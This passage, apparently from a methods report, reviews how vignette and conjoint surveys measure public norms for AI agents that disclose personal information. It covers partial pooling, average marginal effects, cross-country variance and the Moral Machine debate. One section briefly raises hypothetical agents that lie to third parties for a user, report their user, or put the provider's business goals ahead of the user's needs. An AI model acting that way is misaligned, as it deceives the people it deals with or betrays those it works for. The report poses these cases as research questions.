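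Cluster-robust standard errors, which Tran and colleagues used, also correct the margin of error by allowing for any similarity among one person's answers, but they don't show how much people differ. Jasso's separate equations for each respondent do, but they need far more ratings per person than the 30 that Tran and colleagues collected for a model with 24 coefficients. Random slopes are a compromise, since they estimate each person's weights partly from everyone else's.

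There is usually too little data to estimate each respondent's slope for every factor and interaction, so it is sensible to start with the factors on which people have some reason to disagree. A bell curve can also be a poor description of how respondents differ. If half of them welcome a manager's interest in treatment and half resent it, a model with separate groups will describe them better than an average with a wide spread.

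### Contexts with few answers

Suppose only ten people judge the vignette in which Anna's agent tells the manager for the sake of treatment, and two of them accept it. The observed share of 20 percent happens to be right, but with ten answers it could easily have been 10 or 40. The main effects predict 35 percent, using answers from all the other contexts. Partial pooling combines the two figures:

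estimate = w × observed share + (1 − w) × prediction, with w = n / (n + s²/σᵥ²)

Here n is the number of answers in the context, s² is the variance of a single answer, and σᵥ² is the variance of the contexts' true approval rates around the predictions. A mixed model does this automatically when it estimates vⱼ, though it works in log-odds. In percentage points, s² is 20 × 80 = 1,600 when 20 percent approve. The eight predictions in the table miss by 11 points on the usual root-mean-square measure, so σᵥ² is 125. If the observed share stays at 20 percent, the estimate depends on the number of answers as follows:

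| Answers | Weight on the observed share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 28% |
| 50 | 0.80 | 23% |
| 400 | 0.97 | 20% |

Over many contexts with ten answers each, this reduces the typical error from about 13 points to about 8. For a context that nobody has rated, the estimate is the prediction alone, which could well be 20 points off.

The remaining errors are systematic, however, because pooling pulls estimates for exceptional contexts towards the general rule. Finding those exceptions is much of the reason for varying the context. In this example, pooling overstates approval of telling the manager, so the error favours disclosing too much.

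The pull toward the prediction is strongest when exceptions are rare. Suppose the factors predict 95 of a survey's 100 contexts perfectly but miss by 40 points in the other five. Because most contexts fit the rule, σᵥ² is only 80. In one of the five, the predicted acceptance rate is 60 percent and the true rate is 20 percent. If two of ten respondents accept the disclosure, w is one third and the estimate is 47 percent. The model treats most of the 40-point gap as sampling error, although the gap reflects a strong norm against disclosure.

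If researchers can guess which interaction creates the exception, the best remedy is to include it in the model. Otherwise, it helps to collect more answers in contexts where a wrong disclosure would do serious harm, choosing those contexts before seeing the results. Giving v a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve also reduces the pull on large exceptions. Researchers should always publish the observed share and the number of answers beside each pooled estimate, so that developers can see which norms come from people's answers and which come mostly from the model.

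### How often respondents see each level

Many studies report average effects instead of estimates for single contexts. The most detailed debate about such averages comes from conjoint experiments. These are factorial surveys in which respondents usually choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes are randomized. The standard measure is the average marginal component effect, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in 2014. It is the main effect of an attribute on the probability that people choose a profile. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) still lists it among the quantities that conjoint studies most often estimate.

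Any such average depends on how often respondents see each level of the other factors. If a share q of the vignettes in Anna's case feature the doctor, the average effect of treatment in percentage points is

30q − 10(1 − q) = 40q − 10

With doctors and managers equally common, q is 0.5 and the effect is 10 points. But an agent in an office may hear from managers nine times as often as from doctors. With q = 0.1, the effect is −6 points, so the same people now seem to think that a medical purpose makes disclosure worse, although their opinions haven't changed.

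de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. They found that 88 percent showed all levels of each attribute equally often, and that fewer than 4 percent of the studies gave a theoretical reason for their choice of frequencies. Hainmueller and colleagues had recommended equal frequencies as a default, but had also written that researchers should justify the choice.

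To show that this matters, de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 1,583 people each saw ten pairs of candidates, who varied on 13 attributes, and chose one from each pair. The original study had found that being a woman lowered a presidential candidate's chance of being chosen by 2.4 percentage points but made almost no difference for congressional candidates (−0.09 points). Two-thirds of the invented Republicans, however, were neutral on abortion or favored abortion rights, compared with three of the 296 real Republican legislators in the researchers' data. When de la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the profiles to resemble real members of Congress, they found that being a woman was a disadvantage for Republican candidates and an advantage for Democratic ones. The results for presidential candidates barely changed, because the effect of gender there depended little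 on the other attributes.

A factor's average effect shifts only if the factor interacts with another one and the survey shows that other factor's levels at unrealistic frequencies. In Anna's case, the effect of treatment is 40 points higher with the doctor than with the manager, and the doctor's share falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The average effect therefore changes by 40 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −16 points.

The same caution applies to marginal means, which are the average approval or choice rates for all profiles with a given level. They don't require a baseline level, but they are still averages over the combinations the researchers showed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 14,239 people about proposals for regulating AI, mainly reports marginal means.

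For agents, it seems better to spread answers evenly across contexts and estimate approval for each one than to show contexts as often as they occur in real life. Matching real life would waste answers on routine requests and leave very few for unusual ones, such as a manager asking about treatment. Anyone who needs an average can weight the estimates by how often agents meet each context.

With many factors, reweighting depends on a model of what can be a great many interactions. The candidate experiment had 583 coefficients for pairs of attributes within a profile. De la Cuesta and colleagues therefore suggest regularization, which shrinks poorly supported interactions towards zero. Like partial pooling, it gives steadier estimates but can erase a real exception.

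### Averages and majorities

An average effect can also point in the opposite direction from what most people prefer. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) prove this in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, and Imai (2020), in the slides *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces their example of five voters who rank four candidates:

| Rank | Three voters | Two voters |
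|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male Republican | Female Democrat |
| 2 | Female Republican | Female Republican |
| 3 | Male Democrat | Male Democrat |
| 4 | Female Democrat | Male Republican |

Three of the five prefer a man to a woman of the same party, but they care more about party, so gender moves a candidate by only one place in their rankings. The other two care most about gender and put both women first.

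Each candidate can face three opponents. For the first three voters, the men beat two of their three opponents on average and the women beat one, which is an advantage of 1/3 for men. For the other two voters, the women beat 2.5 opponents on average and the men beat 0.5, which is a disadvantage of 2/3 for men. The average effect of being a man is therefore

(3 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3) / 5 = −1/15

or about −7 percentage points, although most of the voters prefer men.

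The measure's defenders, including the researchers who introduced it, accept this arithmetic. They reply that the measure is meant to give an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, not to count how many people prefer the attribute. It gives that effect correctly here, since the women would win more votes on average against randomly drawn opponents.

They also argue that strength of preference should count, because real candidates differ in many ways at once. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate, all else being equal, but this would hardly ever decide their vote. Reporting that a large majority prefers right-handed candidates would make handedness seem important, even though its average effect would be close to zero.

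They also reply that, in practice, a researcher who wants to count how many people prefer an attribute has to infer each person's preference from a handful of choices, and will often get it wrong. Abramson and colleagues partly avoid this problem by calculating upper and lower bounds on the share of people who prefer the attribute. Imai concludes that the two sides disagree only about which quantity is useful, and that the answer depends on the application.

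An agent answering a question about Anna needs the approval rate for the disclosure it is about to make, in that context. This rate counts each respondent once and doesn't depend on how often the survey showed other contexts. Vote share is a natural quantity for elections, but the agent has no use for the average performance of "treatment" against random alternatives. Average effects are still useful for deciding which factors to keep in the next survey.

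If a survey uses ratings, a minority with strong views can outweigh a majority with mild ones, even when each context is estimated separately. For example, if three of five respondents rate a disclosure −1 and the other two rate it 2, the average is 0.2, which is on the acceptable side of neutral although most respondents object. How large a majority an agent should require before it acts is a separate decision, but whoever makes it will need the share who object as well as the average.

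## What surveys have found about AI agents

Only a few surveys have asked how an AI agent should behave when it acts for somebody. The closest to Anna's case is *It's My Agent, Not Me*, for which Guo, Xu and colleagues asked 169 Americans on Prolific in August 2025 to judge messages containing private information. About half of the participants read that a person was sending the messages, and the rest read that the person's AI agent was sending them automatically. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant the role of sender, recipient or subject (the person the information is about). Participants kept the same role and the same kind of sender through ten scenarios drawn from a pool of 60. Senders shared their own information in 20 of the 60 scenarios, which made them the subject too, and someone else's in the other 40.

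### Nine versions of each message

The scenarios came from PrivacyLens, a collection of more than five hundred situations in which passing on information violates a privacy norm. In one, someone messages a mutual friend about the new daily routine of a friend who has survived intimate partner violence. For each scenario, OpenAI's o3 model wrote nine versions of the message, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identifiability.

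The model first wrote the barest and fullest versions of the message. In this scenario, the barest version is "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The fullest version names Emily and mentions her morning jogs in the park, a meeting at Haven of Hope and her first therapy session. The model then combined features of the two to write a detailed anonymous version and a vague version with a name. Finally, it wrote the five versions in between.

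One of the researchers checked 15 randomly chosen scenarios without seeing which levels the model had aimed for. The researcher scored each message from 1 to 3 for detail and for identifiability. A score earned full credit if it matched the intended level and half credit if it was one level off. The average was 0.96 for the four most extreme messages and 0.97 for all nine, whereas random scores would have averaged about 0.5. The model therefore followed its instructions well, at least as judged by someone who knew the definitions. But anonymity also depends on who is reading, since a shared friend who hears that "a friend of mine" went to Haven of Hope may well guess that it was Emily.

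Participants answered yes or no to whether they would "feel comfortable" sending each version, receiving it or having it sent about them. Answers about comfort are a poor measure of norms, and Guo and colleagues call them personal boundaries instead. Participants were instructed to judge the messages by their details and identifiers, which the survey highlighted. This may have made both seem more important than they would in an ordinary message, but any such effect would apply to human senders and agents alike.

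### Names matter more when an agent sends the message

In 72 percent of cases, participants accepted some of the nine versions of a message and rejected others. They accepted all nine in 15 percent of cases and rejected all nine in 13 percent. A rule that only allows or forbids an agent to mention a topic would therefore fail to match participants' preferences in most cases.

Having an agent send the message had no significant overall effect on acceptance, but the results don't rule out a sizable one. When senders shared their own information, the estimated odds of acceptance were 41 percent lower with an agent (95 percent confidence interval from 66 percent lower to 3 percent higher). When they shared someone else's information, the estimated odds were only 7 percent lower.

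The respondent's position had no significant overall effect either. The estimated odds of acceptance were practically the same for subjects as for people passing on the subjects' information, although Guo and colleagues had expected subjects to be the most cautious, since they suffer the harm if private information gets out. Recipients did care less than senders about added detail when senders wrote about themselves, and less about names when senders wrote about someone else.

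Identifying the person a message was about mattered more when an agent sent it. When people shared their own information themselves, naming them made no detectable difference to acceptance, presumably because the recipient already knew who was writing. When an agent shared it, acceptance fell as the message became more identifiable. Naming someone else in a message reduced acceptance whoever sent it, but the reduction was larger with an agent. Delegation did not significantly change the effect of how detailed a message was.

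In an exploratory analysis, the researchers compared acceptance of each version with and without an agent. These were the significant differences:

| Position | Whose information | Version of the message | Change with an agent (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The sender's | Fully identifiable, any level of detail | −28 to −30 |
| Recipient | Someone else's | Fully identifiable, any level of detail | −13 to −15 |
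| Recipient | Someone else's | Anonymous, moderately detailed | +16 |
| Recipient | Someone else's | Anonymous, very detailed | +14 |
| Sender | The sender's | Fully identifiable, general or moderately detailed | −24 |

These differences are less certain than the tests suggest, because the tests treated each scenario as separate evidence even though only about 31 recipients judged messages from people and about 31 others judged messages from agents. A rough adjustment for the similarity of each person's answers gives a margin of error of about 18 points for the sender's own information and 13 to 15 points for someone else's. The drop of 28 to 30 points is well outside its margin, but the recipients' other shifts are borderline.

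The main statistical models have a similar weakness, since they include no random slopes for how people weigh names, even though people differ in this. When the information was about someone else, people with a high need for privacy accepted about 15 percent of fully identifiable messages, compared with 25 percent for people with a low need. The two groups accepted anonymous messages about equally often.

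It is also unclear what people disliked about the agent. It found the information, wrote the message and sent it automatically, so participants may have objected to the sender not checking the message rather than to the use of AI. A version in which the sender approves the agent's draft would separate these explanations.

### Disagreement and the limits of the scenarios

Guo and colleagues measured agreement between two sets of nine yes/no answers as the share that matched. Agreement averaged 0.64 between one person's answers in different scenarios, and 0.59 between different people who judged the same scenario from the same position and with the same kind of sender. Answering by coin toss would give an average of 0.5. An agent would therefore predict its user's answer slightly better from that user's answer about another scenario than from a stranger's answer about the same one, but neither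 prediction would be good.

All 60 scenarios involved violations of privacy norms, which probably made them more alike than the situations an agent ordinarily handles. The survey did not cover routine disclosures, such as telling a doctor about a symptom the doctor needs to treat. Each scenario received only about five sets of answers for each combination of position and sender, too few to estimate acceptance in a single context. All participants lived in the United States.

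The main finding is of limited use for Anna's missed meeting. Her manager already knows whom the reply is about, so the agent can't make it anonymous. It can only choose between less detail ("She is unwell") and more (the name of the disease), and the survey gives no clear evidence that people want less detail from an agent than from a person. The anonymous messages could also be misleading when senders shared their own information. In one scenario, the message attributed an editor's own experience to "some Wikipedia editors". An agent that followed people's preference for anonymity here would hide whose news it was.

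### Which data people let an agent use

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a survey in which 203 Americans imagined training a personal assistant. Each participant made 20 decisions about whether the assistant could share particular data with tools such as a calendar or a banking service. The options were to always share, share once and ask again, refuse once and ask again, or never share.

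Participants chose "always" in 34 percent of decisions overall, but the share varied from 56 percent for entertainment to 22 percent for finance. These areas differ in the data involved as well as in purpose, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of purpose. Comparing decisions about the same tool in different areas comes closer. For sharing with the calendar, participants chose "always" in 55 percent of decisions about health and fitness, and in 44 percent for both work and travel. When permission to share once is also counted, the figures are 90, 91 and 88 percent respectively. The area seems to have affected whether people wanted the assistant to ask again more than whether they would share the data at all.

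A quarter of the decisions included data that the task did not require, and participants were warned that this could happen. Still, only 3 percent of them shared no unnecessary data. Participants were more careful with obviously sensitive data, and withheld social security numbers in 46 percent of the cases where they came up, even though some tasks needed them. People may share a harmless-looking detail because they assume the software needs it. If so, an assistant that treated each permission as a considered judgment would learn to share too much.

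### What makes a use of AI acceptable

Privacy is only one reason to object to an agent. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few moral qualities could predict how acceptable people find very different applications. The study covered 50 personal and 50 organizational applications and surveyed 589 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered either 12 personal or 12 organizational applications. They ticked whether each one was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

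Several of the applications resemble the work of an agent:

| Use of AI | Average acceptability | Share who called it dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring your health and scheduling medical appointments | 4.94 | 1% |
| Answering social invitations and messages for you | 4.43 | 29% |
| Buying and selling stocks for you | 4.00 | 15% |
| Monitoring public spaces for violations of social norms | 3.42 | 21% |
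| Making your dating profile more attractive or successful | 3.23 | 84% |
| Hiring people without human review | 2.73 | 27% |

The five qualities together predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in average acceptability when the researchers predicted each application's rating from a model fitted to the other 99. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 percent, so concerns such as dishonesty add information beyond those two.

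The 91.4 percent is a good measure of how well the method forecasts average ratings, but it overstates how well the qualities explain them, because someone who already dislikes an application may tick every bad quality on the list. To correct for this, Eriksson and colleagues calculated each quality separately among people who accepted an application and people who rejected it, then averaged the two. With these stricter measures, the qualities predicted 46.6 percent of the variation. Both percentages apply to ratings averaged over about 70 people per application. Differences between applications accounted for only 36.7 percent of the variance in individual ratings, so even a perfect forecast of the averages would leave most of that variance unexplained.

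Perceived dishonesty mattered more for organizational uses than for personal ones. Other things being equal, predicted acceptability would be 2.3 points lower for an organizational use if everybody considered it dishonest than if nobody did, compared with 1.2 points for a personal use. Reduced accountability significantly lowered acceptance only for organizational uses. People might therefore judge an evasive reply more harshly when it comes from an employer's agent than when it comes from Anna's own. But the organizational applications included criminal sentencing and missile launches, while the personal ones included grocery orders and dating. A proper test would keep the reply the same and change only whom the agent works for, as the vignettes about Anna do.

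### AI that enforces moral rules

An agent's job can also determine whether people want AI involved. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between deciding what is right and enforcing rules set by others. In four of its five experiments, participants read about a company that assigned either an AI system called Evalu8 or one of its executives to enforce ethical standards, for example in its factories. Participants then rated how likely they would be to buy from the company, on seven-point scales. When the company was a bank, the score also included how appropriate they found the enforcer's actions.

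| Company | Participants | With the AI | With the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes | 259 recruited online | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| Milk | 203 Australian students | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| T-shirts | 193 Australian students | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| Bank | 299 recruited online | 5.24 | 4.21 |

The researchers suggest that the ratings differ because people suspect a human of ulterior motives, such as protecting profits. In the bank experiment, participants attributed stronger ulterior motives to the executive (4.36) than to the AI (3.02), and this statistically accounted for part of the difference in ratings.

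A fourth experiment, with 601 people, tested more directly whether suspicion of humans explains the AI's advantage. Half of the participants learned that the enforcer, human or AI, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethics, which should reduce the advantage if the explanation is right. The bad record sharply lowered purchase intentions, but the AI's advantage was 0.30 points with it and 0.32 without it. Participants still suspected the human more than the AI in both conditions, so the experiment did not equalize suspicion as intended and leaves the explanation open.

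The comparison also favored the AI, because participants learned that the company had financial reasons to cut corners and, in several experiments, that its executives' pay depended on profits. An outside auditor with no stake in the company would be a fairer human alternative. Most of the ratings are also indirect evidence about norms, because people can prefer to buy from a company without thinking that its enforcer behaved properly.

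The fifth experiment removed the word "executive" and named the human Everett. It asked 302 Americans whether the AI or Everett would lead to more ethical outcomes, on a slider from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). When the job was to enforce existing rules, the average was 46.9, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50, but answers varied so widely that many people must have had a clear preference one way or the other. When the job was to decide what the rules should be, the average was 34.5, a clear preference for the human. On average, participants found AI more acceptable as an enforcer than as a decision-maker, but did not prefer it to a human in either job.

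Office agents often both enforce rules and make judgments. An employer might tell its agent never to disclose an employee's diagnosis without consent, which is a rule the agent can enforce. If the only instruction is to share what colleagues need to know, the agent has to decide what that includes. The experiments suggest that people would be more comfortable with an agent enforcing a rule than with one deciding what to share, although none of the experiments involved messages about a colleague.

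### Agents that report, deceive or serve two parties

Few surveys appear to ask directly whether an agent should report its own user, deceive someone for that user, or favor one of two parties it serves. The nearest evidence on reporting comes from *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026, 200 Americans rated four situations, each with a chatbot, an autonomous robot and a remotely operated robot. In one situation, a hospital agent monitors the respondent's emotional state and alerts the care team to signs of distress. Participants were less willing to seek out this service than one that alerts them when an elderly parent falls at home, but more willing to seek it out than one that notices when they are overwhelmed with work and suggests a break.

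The two alerts differ in the setting, the person monitored, the person informed and the type of emergency, so the survey can't show which difference mattered. Participants also rated how glad they were that the services existed for other people higher than their own willingness to use them, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the question was about other people who wanted the service, so the answers don't show that participants would approve of monitoring someone who hadn't agreed to it.

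Telling a care team about distress is also very different from reporting a user's wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to disclose wrongdoing by an organization, with verification and protection against false reports, but it does not measure public support. After a mass shooting in British Columbia, the Canadian news outlet The Logic (2026) surveyed its subscribers and found that 77 percent of respondents supported requiring chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence. Nearly all respondents had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy.

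Verasight's *A slim majority say apps should monitor users and report crime*, a 2023 poll of 2,000 Americans, found much lower support for reporting, with 51 percent agreeing that online services should do this. People may be more willing to accept reporting when it could prevent violence, but the two surveys also differ in country, date and sample, and The Logic's subscribers chose whether to take part. Both surveys asked about companies rather than AI agents. People might expect more loyalty from an agent that an employee chose to handle her own mail, or they might expect it to report her if it found evidence of fraud.

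The item that comes closest to testing deception is the improved dating profile, which most people called dishonest and rated somewhat unacceptable. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a study of preferences that people described in their own words, 18 percent opposed AI that tries to influence its users. One respondent ruled out recommending anything "underhanded, unfair or illegal". Opposing manipulation of users doesn't settle whether an agent may lie to others for a user's benefit. For instance, Anna might want her agent to hide her illness from a client by saying she is traveling.

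Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 Americans about possible conflicts between the user and the company that provides the agent. Each participant considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each area of life, such as travel or personal finance, and rated how far the agent might serve its provider's business goals instead of the participant's own needs. These ratings measure suspicion, not what participants think the agent should do when the interests conflict. The researchers left them out of their main model of how much of a task people wanted AI to do.

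In that model, people who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more, whereas privacy concerns had no independent association with willingness to delegate after accounting for trust and other factors. Privacy may still matter, since people may distrust an agent because of what it could do with their data. When people who wanted some AI involvement described how it should work, 66 percent of the answers included a request for help or collaboration, and 48 percent included a request for the AI to carry out the task or produce the result. Wheeler and colleagues emphasize people's desire for oversight, but only 9 percent of the answers explicitly mentioned, unprompted, reviewing, approving or overriding the AI's work. Knowing that someone would delegate a task also doesn't tell us how the agent should treat everyone else involved.

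### What has been tested for agents

One way to fill these gaps is to assume that agents should follow the norms people apply to each other, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), an experiment on contributing to a group, found no significant difference between human and AI groups in ratings of how acceptable different contributions were. But people in the UK rated an equal split of money as less appropriate when a language model made it, and Guo and colleagues' participants cared more about names when an agent sent the message. Human norms are therefore a reasonable first guess, but they can be wrong about how acceptable an action is and which details matter.

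For role, relationship and purpose, the direct evidence is as follows:

| Feature | Direct evidence about AI agents | What remains an extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's position | Guo and colleagues assigned it at random | Its effect on routine disclosures |
| Agent's job | Nyilasy and colleagues compared enforcing rules with making them | The effect of most other jobs, including office correspondence |
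| Whom the agent works for | Wheeler and colleagues measured suspicion of the provider | How an employer's agent should differ from an employee's |
| Relationship between the people | Recipients varied across Guo and colleagues' scenarios, but not independently of other details | The effect of replacing a doctor with a manager |
| Purpose | The survey on data permissions compared areas such as health and finance | The effect of a new purpose when the data and recipient stay the same |

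The strongest evidence on recipients and purposes comes from Abdi and colleagues' survey of older voice assistants. It gives good reason to expect that people will want Anna's agent to share more with a doctor than with a manager. But none of the agent surveys described here tested that comparison with everything else held constant, or measured whether the preference depends on whom the agent works for. A developer who writes "people accept disclosure to a doctor but not to a manager" into an agent's instructions should label it as a prediction from norms for people and older devices.

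## Measuring disagreement within and between populations

Most of the surveys about AI agents described so far asked only Americans. An assistant like Anna's will also write to people in Seoul and Lagos, and its developer needs to know whether people there would judge its messages differently. The developer also needs to know how much people within one country disagree, because an average can hide two opposed camps.

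Suppose people in many countries rate the vignette in which Anna's agent names her disease to her manager. A researcher can divide the variance of their ratings, the standard measure of how widely they spread, into four parts:

total variance = country + group + person + noise

- The country part comes from differences between the countries' averages.
- The group part comes from differences between groups within a country, such as managers and other employees.
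- The person part comes from lasting differences between members of the same group.
- Noise is whatever would change if the same people answered the same question again, for instance because they misread a sentence the first time.

Suppose differences between countries make up 6 percent of the total variation, differences between groups 10 percent, lasting disagreement between individuals 44 percent, and noise 40 percent. A researcher who asks each person once can estimate the country and group shares but can't separate the other 84 percent into lasting disagreement and noise. Noise adds to the total variation but largely cancels out in a country's average. Countries therefore account for 6 percent of all the variation but 10 percent of the variation that lasts (6 out of 60).

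With several vignettes, countries can also differ about particular contexts. Suppose 60 percent of people in one country accept telling the manager and 40 percent accept telling Anna's brother, while in another country the figures are reversed. Average approval is 50 percent in both, so comparing overall strictness would show no difference, even though the majorities disagree about both recipients. The researcher has to estimate the interaction between country and context to detect this disagreement.

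### Two populations that approve at the same rate

Lasting disagreement and noise can produce the same results in a survey with yes/no answers. In a divided population, the same 60 percent of people always accept a disclosure and the other 40 percent always reject it. In an undecided population, each person accepts the disclosure six times in ten. A researcher who surveys each population once will find 60 percent approval and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in both.

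Asking the same people again separates the two. Everyone in the divided population gives the same answer as before. In the undecided population, the chance that a person says yes twice or no twice is

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

so only 52 percent repeat their answer.

Real populations fall in between, and the researcher can work out where by asking people the same question twice. If a share s of people repeat their answer when asked again, the noise variance is (1 − s) / 2. With 60 percent approval and 80 percent of people repeating their answer, noise accounts for 0.10 of the total variance of 0.24. Lasting differences between people account for the remaining 0.14, or 58 percent. The formula assumes that nobody remembers their earlier answer or has really changed their mind, a difficulty for any experiment with repeated sessions.

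If people in a population disagree with each other but each answers consistently, an agent could ask each user once and rely on the answer. If individuals are undecided, the agent could not rely on a single answer, because the user might well say the opposite next week. In that case, the researcher should check whether the vignette lacks a detail that people need to decide.

### How much countries account for

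The broadest recent evidence on differences between countries comes from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes around the world ask the same questions. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analyzed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, written for NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. Respondents said how much they worried that AI and other machines would take over many jobs within ten years, and how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in their answers.

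This is similar to what researchers find for personality. *The economics of global personality diversity* examined 30 traits in 760,242 people from 135 countries.

In this 2025 analysis, differences between countries account for 3.3 percent of the variance in the median trait, and the share ranges from about 1 percent for gregariousness to 18 percent for cheerfulness.

A small share does not mean that countries agree. In the ISSP data, about 43 percent of Finns worried about jobs, compared with 82 percent of people in the Philippines. Bautista and colleagues used logistic models, for which the usual formula is

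country share = τ² / (τ² + π²/3)

where τ is the standard deviation of the countries' log-odds, and π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance that the model assigns to individuals. If average approval is 60 percent and the country share is 7 percent, τ is about 0.5. A country one standard deviation above the average then approves at 71 percent, and a country one standard deviation below it at 48 percent. The majority can therefore change sides between two fairly ordinary countries.

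The ISSP result doesn't settle how much countries would differ over vignettes about agents. The survey measured each attitude with one question, asked once, so the individual share of more than 93 percent includes measurement error. If half of the variation were noise, countries would account for 10 to 14 percent of the rest. The questions concern worry and comfort, not acceptable conduct, and they don't vary the context. The country share could instead be too high, because the institutes collected the data between late 2022 and early 2026, and some differences between countries may be differences between years.

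In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) came closer to a vignette survey. They asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Combining the six answers reduces noise, but differences between countries still accounted for only 4.8 percent of the variance in the combined score. This estimate is rough because it comes from only nine countries, and if they were a random sample from a larger set, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 16 percent.

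Part of this small difference came from the mix of people in each country. When Jungherr and colleagues accounted for individual attitudes, such as how beneficial people thought AI was and how readily they supported military force, the variance between countries fell by 48 percent. Respondents in every country gave their lowest rating to the system that kills without human intervention. But the gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was larger in the European countries than in China and Taiwan, an interaction that the combined score can't show.

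Countries can differ by much more than chance would predict and still account for little of the variance in individual answers. Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, asked 500 people in each of 20 countries how afraid they were of AI in six occupations, on a scale from 0 to 100. To estimate how much country averages would differ by chance, they built 20 synthetic countries by drawing answers at random from the whole sample. Depending on the occupation, the variance among country averages was 13.2 to 37.1 for the real countries and 1.0 to 4.2 for the synthetic ones. Yet if individual answers have a standard deviation of about 30 points, which would fit the synthetic results, countries account for only about 1 to 4 percent of the total variance.

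The rankings of occupations were also similar across countries. AI judges were the most or second-most feared in all 20, and AI journalists were the least or second-least feared in 17. If judgments of agents follow the same pattern, one country's ranking of disclosures may be a reasonable first guess for another's, although people in the two countries could start to object at different points.

### The Moral Machine and its critics

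The best-known attempt to compare moral judgments about machines across countries is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare. A session consisted of 13 accidents, and the site was available in ten languages. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

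The accidents varied in nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The researchers estimated the average effect of each factor on the chance that visitors spared a character. Visitors most strongly favored humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

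Awad and colleagues used an algorithm to group the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their nine average effects. The algorithm produced three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consisted mainly of Latin America, along with France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one.

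Countries in different clusters may share a preference and differ only in its strength. The researchers standardized each effect before grouping the countries, so a low score means a weaker preference than elsewhere. The analysis also reduces each country to nine averages, which leaves out disagreement among its people.

Visitors to the Moral Machine site chose to take part, and the researchers warned that these participants might not represent their countries. If the site attracted mostly students in one country and mostly engineers in another, the difference between students and engineers would look like a difference between cultures. In support of the results, countries culturally closer to the United States tended to have Moral Machine preferences more similar to those of the United States, with a correlation of 0.49. But agreement with known cultural differences doesn't show that the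 measured size of each preference is right.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine made visitors spare one group or the other and did not let them say that the car should ignore a characteristic. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program such cars, and randomly gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent would save women, but when they could choose equal treatment, 97.9 percent did. The forced choice had therefore suggested that people disagreed, when nearly all of them preferred equal treatment.

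In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answered that the wording made equal treatment more attractive, because the other two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the characteristic. For gender, 92.6 percent still chose that option. But on half of the questions, the share choosing equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. The second study also recruited a different sample, from Mechanical Turk, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

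The reply also reported new data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The middle of a slider meant equal treatment. Visitors most often chose the middle for sex, fitness and social status, even though their earlier choices had favored high-status characters. But they still clearly favored the young, whereas about 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to treat children and elderly people equally.

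The slider data don't resolve this conflict. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's forced choices, which may have influenced where the visitor left it. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the sliders that visitors had moved, but people who move a slider can still leave it close to its starting point. A survey about agents should include the options a real agent would have, such as asking Anna first, and test more than one wording of them.

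### Different values, different scenes and different scales

Two populations may rate a vignette differently because they hold different values, imagine different scenes, or use the answer scale differently. Only the first is a disagreement about norms, but all three can produce the same gap in ratings.

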